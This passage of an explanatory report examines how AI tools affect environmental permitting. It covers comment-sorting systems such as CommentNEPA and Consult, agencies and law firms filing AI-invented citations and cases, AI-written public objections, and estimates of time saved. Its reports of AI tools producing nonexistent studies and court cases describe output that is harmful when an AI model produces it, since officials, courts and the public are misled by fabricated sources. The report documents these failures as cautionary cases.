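*Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (Raab, Nally and colleagues, 2025) describes CommentNEPA, which splits comment letters into separate concerns, sorts and summarises them, and records every prompt and output so that officials can check them. The researchers did not let the model make decisions, and they warned that an agency that misreads or ignores comments because of AI risks lawsuits and a loss of public trust.

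*Who Gets Heeded?* (2026) tested a language model for such errors on public comments about EPA rules. Two people and the model judged 100 pairs, each made up of a comment and a requirement in a rule. Agreement was scored on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. On whether the comment addressed the requirement, the two people scored 1.0 with each other and 0.82 each with the model. On whether the commenter supported or opposed the requirement, they scored 0.95 with each other but only about 0.70 with the model. An official who relied on the model alone would misread some objections, and opponents could use that in court.

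In 2025 the British government used a tool called Consult to sort more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. The sorting took about two hours, and experts spent 22 hours checking it. Another British tool, Extract, turns old planning maps and paper files into digital records. In trials at three English councils it took about three minutes a record, compared with one to two hours by hand. The time saved frees planning officers for other work, but a council still has to vote on a data center.

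In July 2025, Idaho National Laboratory and Microsoft announced an AI system that assembles the safety and engineering reports for a nuclear reactor license application from existing data. Engineers check the reports, and the regulator still has to decide whether the reactor is safe.

### Invented citations

An agency that doesn't check its drafts can lose in court. In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) temporarily barred the federal health department from applying a new policy on teen pregnancy grants. *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (Geigner, 2026) reports that of seven articles the department had cited, two seemed not to exist and three others weren't in the journals it named. The judge found too little evidence for the policy and called it "likely arbitrary and capricious".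 Judges also apply the "arbitrary and capricious" standard to federal permits.

Consultants, who write many impact statements, have had the same trouble. Deloitte admitted that AI had caused citation errors in a report for the Australian government and gave a refund, according to iAfrica. In Canada, a professor said Deloitte had cited a nonexistent paper under her name, Fortune (2025) reported. Schramm (2026), an environmental consultant, warned in the talk *Beyond the hype* that agencies already receive AI-written environmental documents with invented citations and generic text that doesn't describe the site. The talk gave no figures, so it's hard to know how common this is.

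Under BAAJA, a fake citation in a NEPA study won't stop construction, but one that supports a finding under the Endangered Species Act could still stop it. Courts usually defer to agencies because officials are supposed to have applied their expertise, and citing a paper that doesn't exist is good evidence that they didn't.

More often, agencies lose because of weak analysis. In February 2026 a federal court ruled against the Bureau of Land Management over an oil project in Wyoming, partly because of how the bureau had ruled out slower drilling and lower emissions, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Powder River Basin Resource Council v. U.S. Dept. of the Interior* (2026). An AI reviewer might have caught that problem before the bureau approved the project. Still, agencies won 71 percent of the substantive NEPA cases that NAEP, an association of environmental professionals, counted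 in the appeals courts.

### Objections written with AI

Opponents can use AI to search for the same gaps. Schramm describes models that read everything an agency considered, find contradictions between chapters and flag unsupported conclusions. The Guardian reported in November 2025 that a service in Britain called Objector sells AI-written objections to planning applications for £45.

Under BAAJA, people may sue only over issues they raised in their own comments, which gives opponents a strong reason to use such tools. A neighbour who would once have written only about noise can now, at almost no cost, ask a model to read a thousand-page draft and help raise concerns about the river, the birds and the backup diesel generators.

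That strategy works best when there is a draft to read. Gerard reported that the Bureau of Land Management has stopped putting some draft impact statements out for comment. The Interior Department's final rule would limit public comment, according to a law school expert quoted in E&E News' *Interior claws back NEPA regs*. The rule still requires the agency to invite comment when a review begins, but the agency has done little analysis by then for anyone to criticise.

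In public comments, detail achieves much more than volume. An agency has to respond to significant points, but it can answer 10,000 copies of one letter with a single reply. Lawyers who rely on AI can also embarrass themselves by citing cases that don't exist. Techdirt's *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (2026) reports that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, filed a corrected brief that still contained fake cases. Government lawyers have also cited fake cases in immigration litigation, according to Techdirt's *DOJ Now Citing Fake AI-Generated Cases To Keep ICE Detainees Locked Up* (2026).

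### Whether the two uses cancel out

Suppose opponents of a project raise 200 distinct issues, and an expert needs six hours to answer each one. Five experts would finish in six weeks. Now suppose AI helps opponents find 600 real issues and also halves the time each answer takes. The same five experts would need nine weeks, so AI would slow the review overall. If opponents found only 300 issues, the work would take four and a half weeks, and the agency would finish sooner than it would without AI.

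Whether AI helps a project or its opponents more therefore depends on how many real problems the project has. Opponents using AI can find many more good objections to a rushed study of a sensitive site than to a careful study of an old industrial lot. An agency with too many comments can't easily ask for more time, because BAAJA excuses missed deadlines only for events such as natural disasters, national emergencies and long government shutdowns, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

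By making expertise cheaper, AI probably helps opponents more than it helps developers, who could already afford consultants and lawyers. A language model would probably have caught the missing land description that caused the petition in Marana, Arizona, to fail.

AI helps both sides least when elected officials decide by vote. A developer can use it to prepare a strong application quickly and still be rejected unanimously, and council members may give more weight to 200 angry people at a hearing than to 2,000 well-argued letters.

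### The most that instant drafting could save

Researchers rarely break a review down by step, so this division is only an illustration. It uses the median time from official notice to decision for impact statements in 2021–2024, which was about 30 months.

| Step | Months now | Months if drafting were instant |
|---|---|---|
| Opening comment period | 1 | 1 |
| Field surveys | 12 | 12 |
| Writing the draft | 7.5 | 0 |
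| Public comment on the draft | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Answering comments and revising | 5 | 0 |
| Final waiting period and decision | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **30** | **17.5** |

Instant drafting would save 12.5 months, or about 40 percent of the total. If the site needed no new surveys and the 12 months allowed for them were also spent on paperwork, it would save 24.5 months, or about 80 percent. The other five and a half months are comment periods and official decisions, which could be shortened only by changing the rules or by officials working faster.

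The gains reported so far would save much less. Cutting the 7.5 months of writing by 15 percent saves about five weeks. If sorting takes one of the five months spent on comments, cutting it by 94 percent saves another four weeks. Together that is about two months out of 30. Today's models could probably save more, but measuring how much would require a trial that timed whole reviews with and without AI.

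For a data center on private land, the earlier example with fast turbine delivery is a better guide. That project took 27 months, including 9 for zoning, with a 12-month air permit running alongside. Suppose notices, hearings and meeting dates take six of the nine months of zoning, and comments and the official decision take four of the 12 months for the air permit. Instant paperwork would then shorten the project to 24 months. It would save nothing if the turbines took 30 months to arrive. If machines could do each physical step in a month, instant paperwork would shorten the project from 13 months to 7, including 6 for zoning.

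AI could help much more in offices that have more applications than their staff can handle. In the earlier example, a permit office falls behind because applications double every year. If AI let the same staff decide 1,000 applications a year instead of 100, they would keep up through the fourth year and fall behind in the fifth, when 1,600 arrived.
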